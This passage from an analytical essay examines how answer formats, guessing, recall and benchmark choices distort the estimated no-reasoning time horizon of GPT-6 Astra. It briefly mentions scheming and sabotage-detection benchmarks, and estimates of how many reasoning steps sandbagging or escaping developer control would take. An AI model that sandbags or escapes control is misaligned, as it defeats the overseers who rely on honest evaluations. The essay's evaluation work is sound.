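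One of the two questions asked how fitting a mute changes a model of a violin, including whether a certain quantity goes up or down. That quantity was a resonance frequency, which falls because the mute adds mass. The AI model correctly answered "down", but its explanation was that an amplitude falls. The other question asked how many values in a physical system lie below 14. The AI model wrongly treated two of them as identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so its count was still right. Both questions had few plausible answers, even though the researchers had left out multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder.

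These results give a rough guess rate of 2.4%. The models lacked a valid argument in 85 solutions, of which 83 had wrong answers and these two had right ones. With only two correct guesses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 8%. The classification also involved judgement. Physicists and AI reviewers agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79.3% of the time, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers.

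The two studies are compatible, because a small model working on problems far beyond its ability has many more chances to reach a right answer by luck than a leading model that gets 65% of its answers right. But all these solutions come from models that could reason in writing for as long as they needed. In an answer-only test, a model has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far, so informed guesses are probably more common and the 2.4% may be too low.

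### Making answers harder to guess

Requiring a larger answer makes uniform guessing less likely to succeed but may do little about informed guessing. A model that has narrowed the answer down to 20 equally likely candidates has a 1 in 20 chance of guessing it, whether the rules allow a thousand answers or a million. Asking for several quantities helps more. With 20 equally likely candidates for each of two unrelated numbers, the chance of guessing both is 1 in 400. But the model gets extra forward passes to write the second number, which makes the test less strict.

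Some ways of converting an answer into a single integer make guessing easier. When a problem asks for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, 3/7, 7/3 and 1/9 all give 10, so a model that inverted the fraction would still be marked correct.

Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems with very precise answers, such as 8586.00036544592, which are nearly impossible to guess but also nearly impossible for a model to get exactly right. To train a model on these problems, they had to give partial credit, half of it for absolute accuracy and half for relative accuracy. Under their formula, a rough estimate of 8,500 would get almost half marks. An answer-only test with such answers would measure arithmetic precision more than reasoning, and partial credit would again reward approximate guesses.

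A better approach is to write hard free-response problems whose answers are difficult to guess. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* describes one such set, DAFT Math, whose answers are integers. METR wanted to test whether models disclose using a clue that gives away the answer. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic had added clues to multiple-choice questions that its model Claude had previously got wrong, and assumed that any newly correct answer came from the clue. That assumption is risky because a model guessing among four options would be right a quarter of the time even if it ignored the clue. METR therefore switched to DAFT Math and used only problems that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts without a clue.

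Requiring ten failures removes the most guessable problems but leaves many others. If guesses are independent, a problem with a 20% guess rate has an 11% chance of passing the screen, and one with a 5% guess rate has a 60% chance. A horizon study couldn't apply this screen to the model it is testing, because that would remove all the model's successes. It could instead screen the longest problems with a much weaker model, whose correct answers would probably be guessed or memorized.

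Researchers can also test several versions of each problem. Cavalin and colleagues did this for multiple-choice questions by shuffling the options, replacing wrong ones with "none of the above", or leaving only the correct option and one wrong one. A question with five options produces 26 versions, and under their strictest rule, a model gets credit only if it answers all 26 correctly. On medical exam questions, this rule lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by at least 10 percentage points.

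That rule makes lucky guesses very unlikely, but it also penalizes small slips. A model with an independent 2% chance of a slip on each version would get all 26 right only 59% of the time. Part of GPT-4o's loss could come from such slips.

Numeric problems need fewer versions, because each guess is less likely to succeed. If the guess rate is 5% and the guesses are independent, the chance of getting two versions with different numbers right is 0.25%. Two versions are also enough to estimate the guess rate itself:

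c = (share right on the first version but wrong on the second) / (share wrong on the first)

Suppose there are 1,000 problems, and the model solves 400 in both versions and guesses on the other 600 with a 10% chance of success. In the first version, it gets 60 of the 600 right and 540 wrong. In the second, it gets 54 of those 60 wrong. Dividing 54 by 540 gives the 10% guess rate, which researchers could use in the chance-correction formula in place of the 0.1% for a uniform guess. Slips would make the estimate too high, because a problem the model can solve but gets wrong in the second version looks the same as a lucky guess in the first.

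Testing a model on new versions of a problem doesn't reveal a shortcut that works on every version. If the largest triangle is equilateral in both versions, a model that assumes this will get both right, and its final answers will match those of a model that can prove it.

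## Tasks that cannot be graded without an explanation

If a shortcut gives the right answer on every version of a problem, a grader can detect it only by reading the model's argument. Some tasks ask for the argument itself. A proof, a justified diagnosis or a defended plan needs reasons as well as a conclusion, and an answer-only test doesn't allow the model to write them down.

### Why proofs and answer-only tests conflict

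One proof that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n rewrites the expression as (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive whole numbers. At least one of them is even and one is a multiple of 3, so the product is a multiple of 6. The sentences a grader marks are also the reasoning, so a model can't give the proof without producing a chain of thought.

Researchers could relax the no-reasoning rule and let the model write a proof with nothing before it. But each sentence could build on the ones already written, and the proof would make the reasoning visible, so the result wouldn't measure hidden reasoning.

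Proofs also take a lot of work to grade. *MathArena* had experts write a marking scheme for its olympiad proofs and had two judges mark each solution independently. *QEDBENCH* recruited 48 experts, who spent more than 1,000 hours on about 1,300 university-level proofs, or roughly 45 minutes per proof.

AI judges are cheaper but too lenient. The same team had seven of them mark the proofs. Of the proofs that the experts had failed, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which the team considered the strongest judge, passed 38.0%. In a horizon dataset, GPT-5.2 Pro's leniency would act like a guess rate of 38%, so a model that could prove half of the long problems would score about 69% on them. Newer judges may be stricter, but researchers would have to check them against experts first.

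### Turning an explanation into a short answer

Researchers can still include many of these tasks by asking instead for a short answer that a person would normally need the reasoning to find.

| Original task | Short version | Chance that a uniform guess is right | What nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a claim | Choose the valid one of two proofs | 50% | Whether the model could have found the proof |
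| Review an argument | Give the number of the first faulty step | 10% with ten steps | Whether the model knows what is wrong with the step |
| Plan several moves ahead | Name the next move | About 3% in a chess position with 30 legal moves | The rest of the plan |
| Devise and defend a plan | Give its cost, length or another number | Low if many numbers are possible | Whether the model has a workable plan |

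Other tasks cannot be graded from a short answer such as a letter or number. To judge whether a doctor's reasons would persuade a colleague, or whether a planner can answer objections that nobody listed in advance, a grader needs to read the explanation.

Even a sensible conversion can remove the hard part of a proof task. The claim about n³ − n could become the question "What is the largest whole number that divides n³ − n for every n?" The answer is 6, which a model can find by trying two values. The expression equals 6 when n is 2 and 24 when n is 3, and 6 is the largest number that divides both. The model can therefore answer correctly without showing that 6 works for every n, as the proof required.

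Plans have the same problem. Suppose three jobs take 2, 3 and 4 hours and two machines are available. The shortest finishing time is 5 hours, with the first two jobs on one machine and the third on the other. A model can also get 5 by halving the total of 9 hours and rounding up, without assigning any job to a machine.

### Can models judge an argument?

Asking a model to find a flaw seems closer to the original task, because the model has to assess an argument. But the model may judge the argument mainly by its conclusion. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* with 1,001 solutions to school and contest problems that had the right answer but bad reasoning. They made these from correct solutions by deleting a necessary step, shuffling the steps, removing a fact from the question, or replacing the reasoning with circular assertions. Nine models graded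 each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

The models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems and marked down at least 97.4% of a separate set of flawed solutions with wrong answers. When a flawed solution had the right answer, GPT-5 detected only 51.6% of the flaws, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, detected 83.4%. In a test on easier problems, 195 people noticed 74.5% of such flaws and solved 80.8% of the problems.

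A further experiment shows how much the final answer affects the models' verdicts. The researchers took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added one to each final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models then rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of them.

If the flawed solutions in a "find the flaw" task also have wrong answers, a model can do well by solving the problem and comparing answers, so the task mostly measures problem-solving. Using flawed solutions that reach the right answer prevents this. The models in this study could reason at length before grading, so they might notice even fewer flaws in an answer-only test.

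Some of the flaws are debatable, though. People did little better than chance on solutions with a missing step, and the six graded examples in the models' instructions included a shuffled solution but none with a missing step. In another problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. Astra gave full marks to a solution that based its answer of 20 trucks on an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". The grade was generous, but the solution did validly check that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles.

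Naming the exact step that is wrong is harder than noticing that something is wrong, and the models in Yeadon and colleagues' physics study usually failed to name it.

Converting a task also changes how long it takes people. Sun and colleagues found that people spent less time grading a solution than solving a problem, while the models wrote more when grading flawed solutions than when solving. If a typical problem takes a person four minutes to solve and its solution takes two minutes to grade, a model that succeeds half the time at both has a four-minute horizon for solving and a two-minute horizon for grading. Researchers therefore have to time people on the converted task instead of reusing the times for the original.

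### The suite's related pairs

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the no-reasoning suite has three subjects with questions in two formats. The table gives raw scores, with the number of questions Astra answered in brackets. Shell commands are typed instructions to a computer's operating system.

| Subject | More restricted format | GPT-5.5 | Astra | Freer format | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
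|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic scheming | Numeric answer (106) | 68% | 92% | Open-ended reply (97) | 36% | 85% |
| A-levels | Multiple choice (605) | 81% | 89% | Text answer (3,346) | 69% | 78% |
| Shell commands | Multiple choice (52) | 100% | 100% | Written command (119) | 88% | 87% |

Both models scored higher in the more restricted format every time. However, the two formats use different sets of questions, which vary in number and may also differ in content, so the gaps can't be attributed entirely to format.

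The gap is most striking on the strategy questions, where GPT-5.5 scored 32 points lower on the open-ended version, far more than random variation would produce with about a hundred questions in each set. Astra's 7-point gap is within its margin of error of about 9 points.

The answer format therefore affects how much progress the test shows. Astra's odds of success were about five times GPT-5.5's on the numeric questions and ten times on the open-ended ones. Part of the difference could come from Astra's prompt, since an instruction to put the final answer first makes little sense for an open-ended reply.

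Astra did slightly worse on the open-ended questions than on the numeric ones, yet the curve fitted to the open-ended questions gives a longer horizon (2.1 hours, compared with 7.7 minutes), possibly because people need longer to write a full reply, so each success counts as a longer task. The team considers neither figure reliable, because Astra got nearly all the numeric questions right and the interval for the open-ended ones is extremely wide.

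Guessing probably explains part of the A-level gap. If the multiple-choice questions have four options, correcting for chance lowers the multiple-choice scores to about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 85% for Astra. This shrinks the gap between formats from 12 points to 6 for GPT-5.5 and from 11 to 7 for Astra. The comparison reveals little about explanations anyway, because the team counts the text questions as short-answer tasks too.

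The shell-command pair shows how grading can make a comparison inconclusive. Both models saturated the multiple-choice questions, so those can't show whether Astra is better. The written commands needed a grader, and the team dropped 8 of the 127 questions because it couldn't interpret the grader's output. Astra's score would have been about 82% if it had got all eight wrong and 88% if it had got them all right. GPT-5.5's one-point lead is much smaller than that six-point range, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is better.

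With gaps this varied, there is no single correction that would convert a score in one format into a score in the other.

### What a final answer leaves out

In 2025, the three best models in *MathArena* averaged 86% to 88% on short-answer contests. They received 19% to 24% of the marks on the proofs of the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), where the median human contestant received 35.7%.

Proof-writing probably does not explain the whole drop. *MathArena* warns that the two contests are hard to compare, because students qualify for the olympiad by doing very well on the AIME. The olympiad also had only six problems, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned nearly all its marks on two of them.

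The results are also old. In *QEDBENCH*, experts passed 86.4% of the proofs by Gemini 3.0 Pro, a later model. This shows that a leading model can write many good proofs when it is free to reason first, but the problems were university problems, so the figure doesn't measure how much models have improved at olympiad proofs.

Marking the same solutions separately for answer and method gives a cleaner comparison. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* for eleven models on hard questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of AI judges flagged solutions that replaced an essential step with guessing, searching or recall. The share of correct answers flagged ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1. Without the flagged answers, GPT-5.5's score falls from 48.1% to 38.0%.

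The panel also flagged a larger share of solutions on harder problems: 2.2% on textbook problems, 28.3% on contest problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, including solutions with wrong answers. If harder problems also take people longer, final-answer grading would give the most undeserved credit to the longest tasks, which could lengthen a horizon.

Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts had identified and wrongly flagged only 17% of the sound solutions. This holds for the sample the experts labelled, where about 35% of solutions used shortcuts, but it may not hold when shortcuts are rarer, because there are more sound solutions to flag by mistake. At the same error rates, the panel would overcount shortcuts whenever their true share was below about 30%, and the 21% reported for GPT-5.5 could correspond to a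 true share of 9%.

The definition of a shortcut is also questionable. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, the problem gives the 32-digit product of six consecutive primes and asks for the primes. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby numbers until it found six primes with the right product. They count this as a shortcut because the model searched for the answer instead of deriving it. But every whole number has only one prime factorization, so finding a match proves the answer is correct.

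Their results still suggest a risk in converting explanations to numbers. They think whole-number answers may be easier to search for than formulas, though they call the evidence only suggestive. If they are right, a proof turned into a question with a whole-number answer would be easier to solve by a shortcut.

Grading the whole argument may also reduce the effect of item contamination. *QEDBENCH* found solutions online for 88 problems and none for 126. Proofs for the first group scored only 0.017 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and their pass rate was 1.1 percentage points higher. Most models in *MathArena* had a much larger advantage on the 2024 AIME.

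That is encouraging but not conclusive. The margin of error on the difference in pass rates would be nearly 6 points even if every proof counted as independent evidence. *QEDBENCH* also reworded all the problems, which could have made memorized solutions harder to recall regardless of the grading method. If proofs do resist contamination, a dataset without them loses some protection against it.

### Does leaving these tasks out raise or lower the horizon?

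The published horizon may be too high for the omitted tasks. Nwadike and colleagues describe reasoning as a search in which each step depends on the result of the previous one, and the solver has to decide when to stop. They argue that a model can't do this reliably in a single pass, because harder problems need more steps. Proofs and plans often require such a search, whereas a model may be able to reach a short answer through a shortcut. A model with a 20-minute horizon on the current suite could therefore have a much shorter horizon for planning it can't write down.

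GPT-5.5's results on the strategy questions fit this view, since it did far worse when it had to write a full reply. *QEDBENCH* suggests that the size of the effect would depend on which tasks researchers added. In its tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed all the proofs about differential equations, which often follow a standard method, but only 27.3% of those in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct something new. The model could reason in writing on both, so these results don't show how large the difference would be in an answer-only test.

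However, a longer output can also make a task easier, because it gives the model more forward passes. Nwadike and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an idealized language model can carry out any t-step computation if it can write t intermediate tokens. Real models are less capable, but a model writing a program can still decide on the program's structure in the first few lines and rely on it later. Astra solved 79% of the Codeforces problems, which are generation tasks, without any reasoning beforehand.

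On average, the suite's generation tasks weren't harder than its short-answer tasks. Across the six generation benchmarks, Astra averaged 78% and GPT-5.5 averaged 63%. Across the 31 short-answer benchmarks, they averaged 76% and 56%, respectively. Adding the generation tasks lengthens Astra's pooled horizon. But a program or shell command can succeed without an explanation, so these tasks are poor substitutes for proofs and defended plans.

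The direction of the bias is unsettled because nobody has measured these effects separately. Tasks that need an explanation may require more steps than a model can carry out without writing them down, but writing the explanation lets the model work through some of them. Converting the task to a short answer removes that help, but it also makes guessing easier and changes how long the task takes a human. Existing comparisons change several of these factors at once.

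A better experiment would use the same problems in three conditions. Researchers could ask a model for a numeric answer immediately, after filler as long as a typical proof, or at the end of a proof it writes without any prior reasoning. Comparing the first two conditions would show how much the extra computation helps, and comparing the last two would show how much the model gains from reading its own steps. Experts could then grade the proofs to count how many right answers had sound arguments. The researchers would also time people separately on the numeric and proof versions. At 45 minutes per proof, grading 100 problems would take about 75 hours.

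## How far dataset choices move the estimated horizon

Nobody knows whether leaving out proofs and plans makes the published horizon too long or too short. Recalled and guessed answers usually make it too long, and a short calculation roughly shows by how much.

### Converting recalled and guessed answers into minutes

Suppose that at every task length a model gets a share f of the problems right by recall or guessing, and solves the others at its true rate p(t). Its observed success rate is then:

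observed rate = f + (1 − f)p(t)

Statisticians use the same form to allow for guessing in exams. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) gives each question its own guessing parameter, the chance that a model with minimal ability gets it right. The f used here is a single number for the whole dataset. The suite's team already corrects scores for chance, so f mainly represents recalled answers and informed guesses, which that correction misses.

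The observed horizon is the length at which the observed rate is one half. At that length p(t) equals (1/2 − f)/(1 − f), so the odds of really solving the problem are 1 − 2f. Those odds also equal (h/t)^b, where h is the true horizon and b the steepness of the curve. Solving for t gives:

observed horizon = h(1 − 2f)^(−1/b)

The observed horizon equals the true one when f is zero and grows without limit as f approaches one half. If a model got half of all problems right by recall or guessing, its success rate would never fall to 50%, even on problems that take a person years, so the observed horizon would have no finite value.

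The table shows how many times too long the horizon would be for several values of f. These are illustrative calculations, not published estimates. The steepness of 0.554 comes from the September 2026 fit that includes the ten hypothetical benchmarks, and the steepness of 0.276 comes from the fit to the 31 real short-answer benchmarks alone.

| Share recalled or guessed (f) | Steepness 0.276 | Steepness 0.554 | Steepness 1 |
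|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 28 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 340 | 18 | 5.0 |
| f needed for a tenfold error | 24% | 36% | 45% |

At a steepness of 0.554, an f of 5% is a minor problem. Astra's estimated horizon is 18.7 minutes, and its true horizon would be about 15.5 minutes if f were 5% and about 7.4 minutes if f were 20%.

The error in the pooled horizon depends on the share of memorized answers across the whole pool. If Astra had memorized a fifth of the competition mathematics answers and nothing else, f would average only 0.6% over the 31 benchmarks, and the pooled horizon would be 2% to 5% too long. The error would be larger if contest problems make up much of the data near the 50% point. A horizon measured only on mathematics, like the UK AI Security Institute's, has no other subjects to dilute the effect of memorized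 answers.

The institute's estimate for Astra was 8.6 times its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models really had the same horizon, only Astra benefited from recall, and the institute's curve also had a steepness of 0.554, Astra's f would have to be about 35% to produce this ratio.

### Limits of the calculation

Fitting an ordinary logistic curve gives a slightly different observed horizon from the formula. In the earlier example, a model with a four-minute horizon and a steepness of 1 solves 80% of one-minute problems and 20% of sixteen-minute problems. If f is 20%, it scores 84% and 36%, and the formula gives an observed horizon of 6.7 minutes. But a logistic curve drawn through those two scores crosses one half at 7.8 minutes.

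The gap widens if the dataset has longer problems. On problems that take 64 minutes, the same model's true success rate is 6% and its observed rate is 25%. A curve through the one-minute and 64-minute scores crosses one half at 12 minutes. Only the problem lengths differ between the two cases. A logistic curve has to fall towards zero on very long problems, but the observed rate never falls below f, so the fitted curve is flatter. A real fit uses many more lengths, but the floor would distort it in a similar way.

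Recall therefore also lowers the fitted steepness, in this example from 1 to 0.81 with the 16-minute problems and to 0.67 with the 64-minute ones. If recall flattened Astra's curve too, its true steepness would be higher than the fitted one, and the table would exaggerate the error. But the value of 0.554 also depends on ten benchmarks that nobody ran, and the real data gave a much flatter curve, so it isn't clear which column is closest to the truth.

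Vision researchers include such a floor in the curve they fit. The curve in *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry* has one parameter for how often people report seeing a light of zero intensity and another for how often they miss a bright one. A horizon study could do the same, but it would need many long problems, which the suite lacks, to tell a high floor from a gently sloping curve.

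The share f may also vary with length. The exact crossing depends only on f near the crossing, but a fitted curve depends on the scores at every length, and better scores on short tasks can lower the estimated horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a test on Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon for software tasks was about 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

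Recall that helped only with short problems could therefore shorten a strong model's horizon. Wrong answer keys on easy problems could lengthen it.

### Astra's horizon with different sets of tasks

The choice of tasks affects Astra's estimated horizon at least as much as a large amount of recall would. The table gives four fits from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*.

| Tasks in the fit | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
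|---|---|---|---|
| 31 short-answer benchmarks | 2.5 hours | 13.1 minutes to far beyond the suite's range | 60 seconds |
| The same, plus 10 hypothetical benchmarks | 18.7 minutes | 8.2 minutes to 1.0 hour | 1.5 minutes |
| 31 short-answer and 6 generation benchmarks | 4.1 hours | 35.2 minutes to 1,157 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| The same, plus 10 hypothetical benchmarks | 25.4 minutes | 13.0 minutes to 1.3 hours | 1.8 minutes |

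Adding the generation tasks lengthens the horizon by about 60% without the hypothetical benchmarks and by about 35% with them. Both changes are small compared with the intervals. Adding the hypothetical benchmarks has a much larger effect, shortening the horizon on the short-answer tasks to about an eighth of its length.

The 80% horizon varies by less than a factor of two across the four fits, while the 50% horizon varies by a factor of 13. The suite has plenty of short tasks for estimating where Astra's success rate falls to 80%, but too few long ones for estimating where it falls to 50%.

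The 2.5-hour figure is hard to take literally. With a steepness of 0.276, the curve predicts that Astra would still solve 27% of problems that take a person 96 hours. Its success rate would fall to 20% only at about 380 hours, or more than nine working weeks. The suite doesn't test Astra on problems that long. The curve is nearly flat because Astra gets almost everything right on many of the real benchmarks, and the fit extends it far past the data.

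The ten hypothetical benchmarks lower the curve. Each has 500 questions, and their human times range from 2 to 96 hours. The short-answer fit weights its 41 benchmarks equally, so these ten make up nearly a quarter of the total weight.

They also tried other numbers and lengths. The next table gives the median horizon for some of these combinations.

| Human time where the hypothetical benchmarks start | 1 benchmark | 3 benchmarks | 10 benchmarks | 20 benchmarks |
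|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.1 hours | 37 minutes | 18 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 4 hours | 1.2 hours | 43 minutes | 24 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 32 hours | 1.6 hours | 60 minutes | 36 minutes | 28 minutes |

With exactly ten benchmarks, the median horizon is 18 minutes if the benchmarks start at one hour, and 36 minutes if they start at 32 hours. The number of benchmarks matters more than their length. Going from one benchmark to twenty cuts the horizon by a factor of three to five, and no evidence determines the right number.

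### The objection to the hypothetical benchmarks

In the comments, a reader named Daniel asked why it was reasonable to assume a score of zero. He argued that the assumption contradicted the logistic curve, since adding the zeros changed the estimate. If the team believed the curve, he wanted to know what other evidence supported the zeros. He was right about the contradiction, because the curve fitted to the real benchmarks predicts about 52% success on two-hour problems.

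The author replied that the logistic curve isn't informative either when a model saturates so many tasks. Astra also does badly on some short benchmarks, such as Sudoku and KenKen (a number-grid puzzle with arithmetic), so it seemed reasonable to assume that it would fail a few benchmarks of very long tasks. Adding just three such benchmarks, at 32, 64 and 128 hours, would lower the median to 60 minutes, with an interval from 11 minutes to 5.9 hours. The author conceded that the method was "not super principled".

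Daniel accepted that Astra would fail some benchmarks, but not that it would fail every benchmark above two hours. He wouldn't have been surprised by a 60% success rate on tasks of two to four hours.

The reply's argument against the 2.5-hour figure is good, but its argument for zeros at two hours is weaker. Astra's failures on Sudoku and KenKen are on short puzzles, so they show that some kinds of task are hard for it at any length. It would probably fail a two-hour KenKen, but it might solve a two-hour task of a kind it handles well. Predicting zeros also means assuming that Astra would recall none of the answers. If it had memorized a fifth of the answers at every length, it would score about 20% on the long benchmarks too.

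The lower end of the estimate depends much less on this dispute than the upper end does. In all the combinations the team tried, the interval starts between 6 and 11 minutes, and with no hypothetical benchmarks it starts at about 13 minutes. The upper end ranges from 28 minutes to 219 hours. The one-hour upper end of the team's published range therefore results mostly from the assumption.

### Removing saturated benchmarks

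The team's other approach was to drop the benchmarks on which Astra's performance hardly varied from question to question. This requires no invented data and gives a horizon of 9.2 minutes on the short-answer tasks. The team thinks this figure is probably too low, because the filter removes the tasks Astra is best at.

The filter is especially misleading for comparisons over time. Suppose an old model scores 40% and 20% on two benchmarks of ten-minute tasks, and a new one scores 100% and 40%. The average rises from 30% to 70%. If researchers drop the first benchmark for the new model because it is saturated, the new model's average is only 40%, and the measured gain shrinks from 40 points to 10. GPT-5.5 saturated four benchmarks and Astra ten, so the filter would leave Astra with a harder set of tasks than GPT-5.5.

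### Differences between benchmarks

Fitting a separate curve to each benchmark avoids pooling but produces very different horizons. The team considers only 16 of the 37 benchmarks usable, because the others are saturated or have intervals that span more than a factor of 100. The table shows some of the 16.

| Benchmark | Raw score | Horizon from the full data | Bootstrap median |
|---|---|---|---|
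| Detecting sabotage from actions alone | 54% | 1.5 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Competition mathematics | 77% | 15.2 minutes | 24.3 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 55% | 4.6 minutes | 5.7 minutes |
| Sudoku | 31% | 2.7 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 78% | 37 seconds | 1.2 minutes |
| KenKen | 15% | 32 seconds | 15 seconds |

The horizon for competition mathematics is 28 times as long as the one for KenKen. Large gaps also appear outside answer-only tests. METR (2026) reports that agents' horizons are similar in software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because the models perceive images poorly.

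These differences help explain why the pooled horizon is so sensitive to the mix of tasks in the dataset. Suppose Astra always solves one kind of 30-minute task and never solves another. If the first kind makes up 60% of the dataset's 30-minute tasks, Astra succeeds on 60% of them and its horizon is above 30 minutes. If the first kind makes up 40%, its horizon is below 30 minutes, even though Astra's abilities are the same.

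The two columns of horizons also differ from each other. For competition mathematics, the horizon from the full data is 15.2 minutes, which is below the entire bootstrap interval. The bootstrap adds uncertainty to the human times, which probably flattens the curves. A flatter curve makes long horizons longer and short ones shorter. Consistent with this, in 15 of the 16 usable benchmarks the bootstrap median is longer than the full-data horizon when Astra scores above 50% and shorter when it scores below. The suite's 24.3 minutes and the institute's 30.9 minutes agree less closely than they appear to, because the suite's other estimate is half the institute's.

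The post suggests comparing GPT-5.5's 3.0 minutes with the median of Astra's usable benchmarks, which it puts at 2 to 3 minutes. The median of the 16 listed values is about 4 minutes, and only the median of the 13 short-answer ones is close to the post's figure. The comparison is poor with either median, because GPT-5.5's figure pools all the short-answer benchmarks, while Astra's leaves out those it has saturated. It would imply that Astra had barely improved on GPT-5.5, although Astra's raw scores are much higher on average.

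For safety, a pooled horizon may matter less than the horizon on tasks that resemble the feared behaviour. Subramani counts reasoning steps instead of minutes. He guesses that simple sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) takes at most about three steps, while escaping from a developer's control would take many. He says these are only guesses, but a pooled horizon in minutes doesn't establish the horizon on such tasks either.

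### Errors that cancel between models and errors that grow

Some errors affect every model equally. If the human times are all twice as long as they should be, every horizon doubles and the ratio between any two models stays the same. Recall and guessing also leave this ratio unchanged if f and b are the same for both models, because the formula then multiplies both horizons by the same factor. An error that is constant across models doesn't change the estimated doubling time.

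But f probably rises over time. Newer models have had more opportunity to train on public problems, and more capable models are likely to make better guesses. Suppose f is 5% for an old model and 20% for a new one. At a steepness of 0.554, their estimated horizons would be 1.2 and 2.5 times the true values, so a real doubling would look like about a fourfold rise.

Converting scores into minutes can also exaggerate a real improvement. Astra's odds of success on competition mathematics are about five times GPT-5.5's. If the odds rose by that factor at every length, the horizon would become five times as long with a steepness of 1, but about 20 times as long with a steepness of 0.554. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting each model's estimated ability instead when the conversion to human time is in doubt, although recalled answers would still inflate that estimate.

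Other errors grow as models approach the limits of a dataset. When METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting for software tasks, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20% and earlier models' horizons changed less. Those tasks test agents, but Astra is similarly close to the limits of the no-reasoning suite. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

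Removing the 15% of METR's tasks that are public changed most models' horizons by no more than 5% to 10%, but the horizon of Opus 4.6, then the leading model, dropped by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7.2. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of AI research tasks that involve optimization, which Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at. A drop like this can be a sign of contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the tasks, and METR suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

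Errors in human times also matter more for the longest tasks. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Tasks that appear to be among the longest are likely to have overestimated times, which lengthens the estimated horizons of the strongest models. One rough correction would shorten the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. The same correction has little effect on models before Claude Opus 4.5.

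More long tasks would reduce several of these problems. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours in 2025, when the leading models' horizons were in that range. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest.
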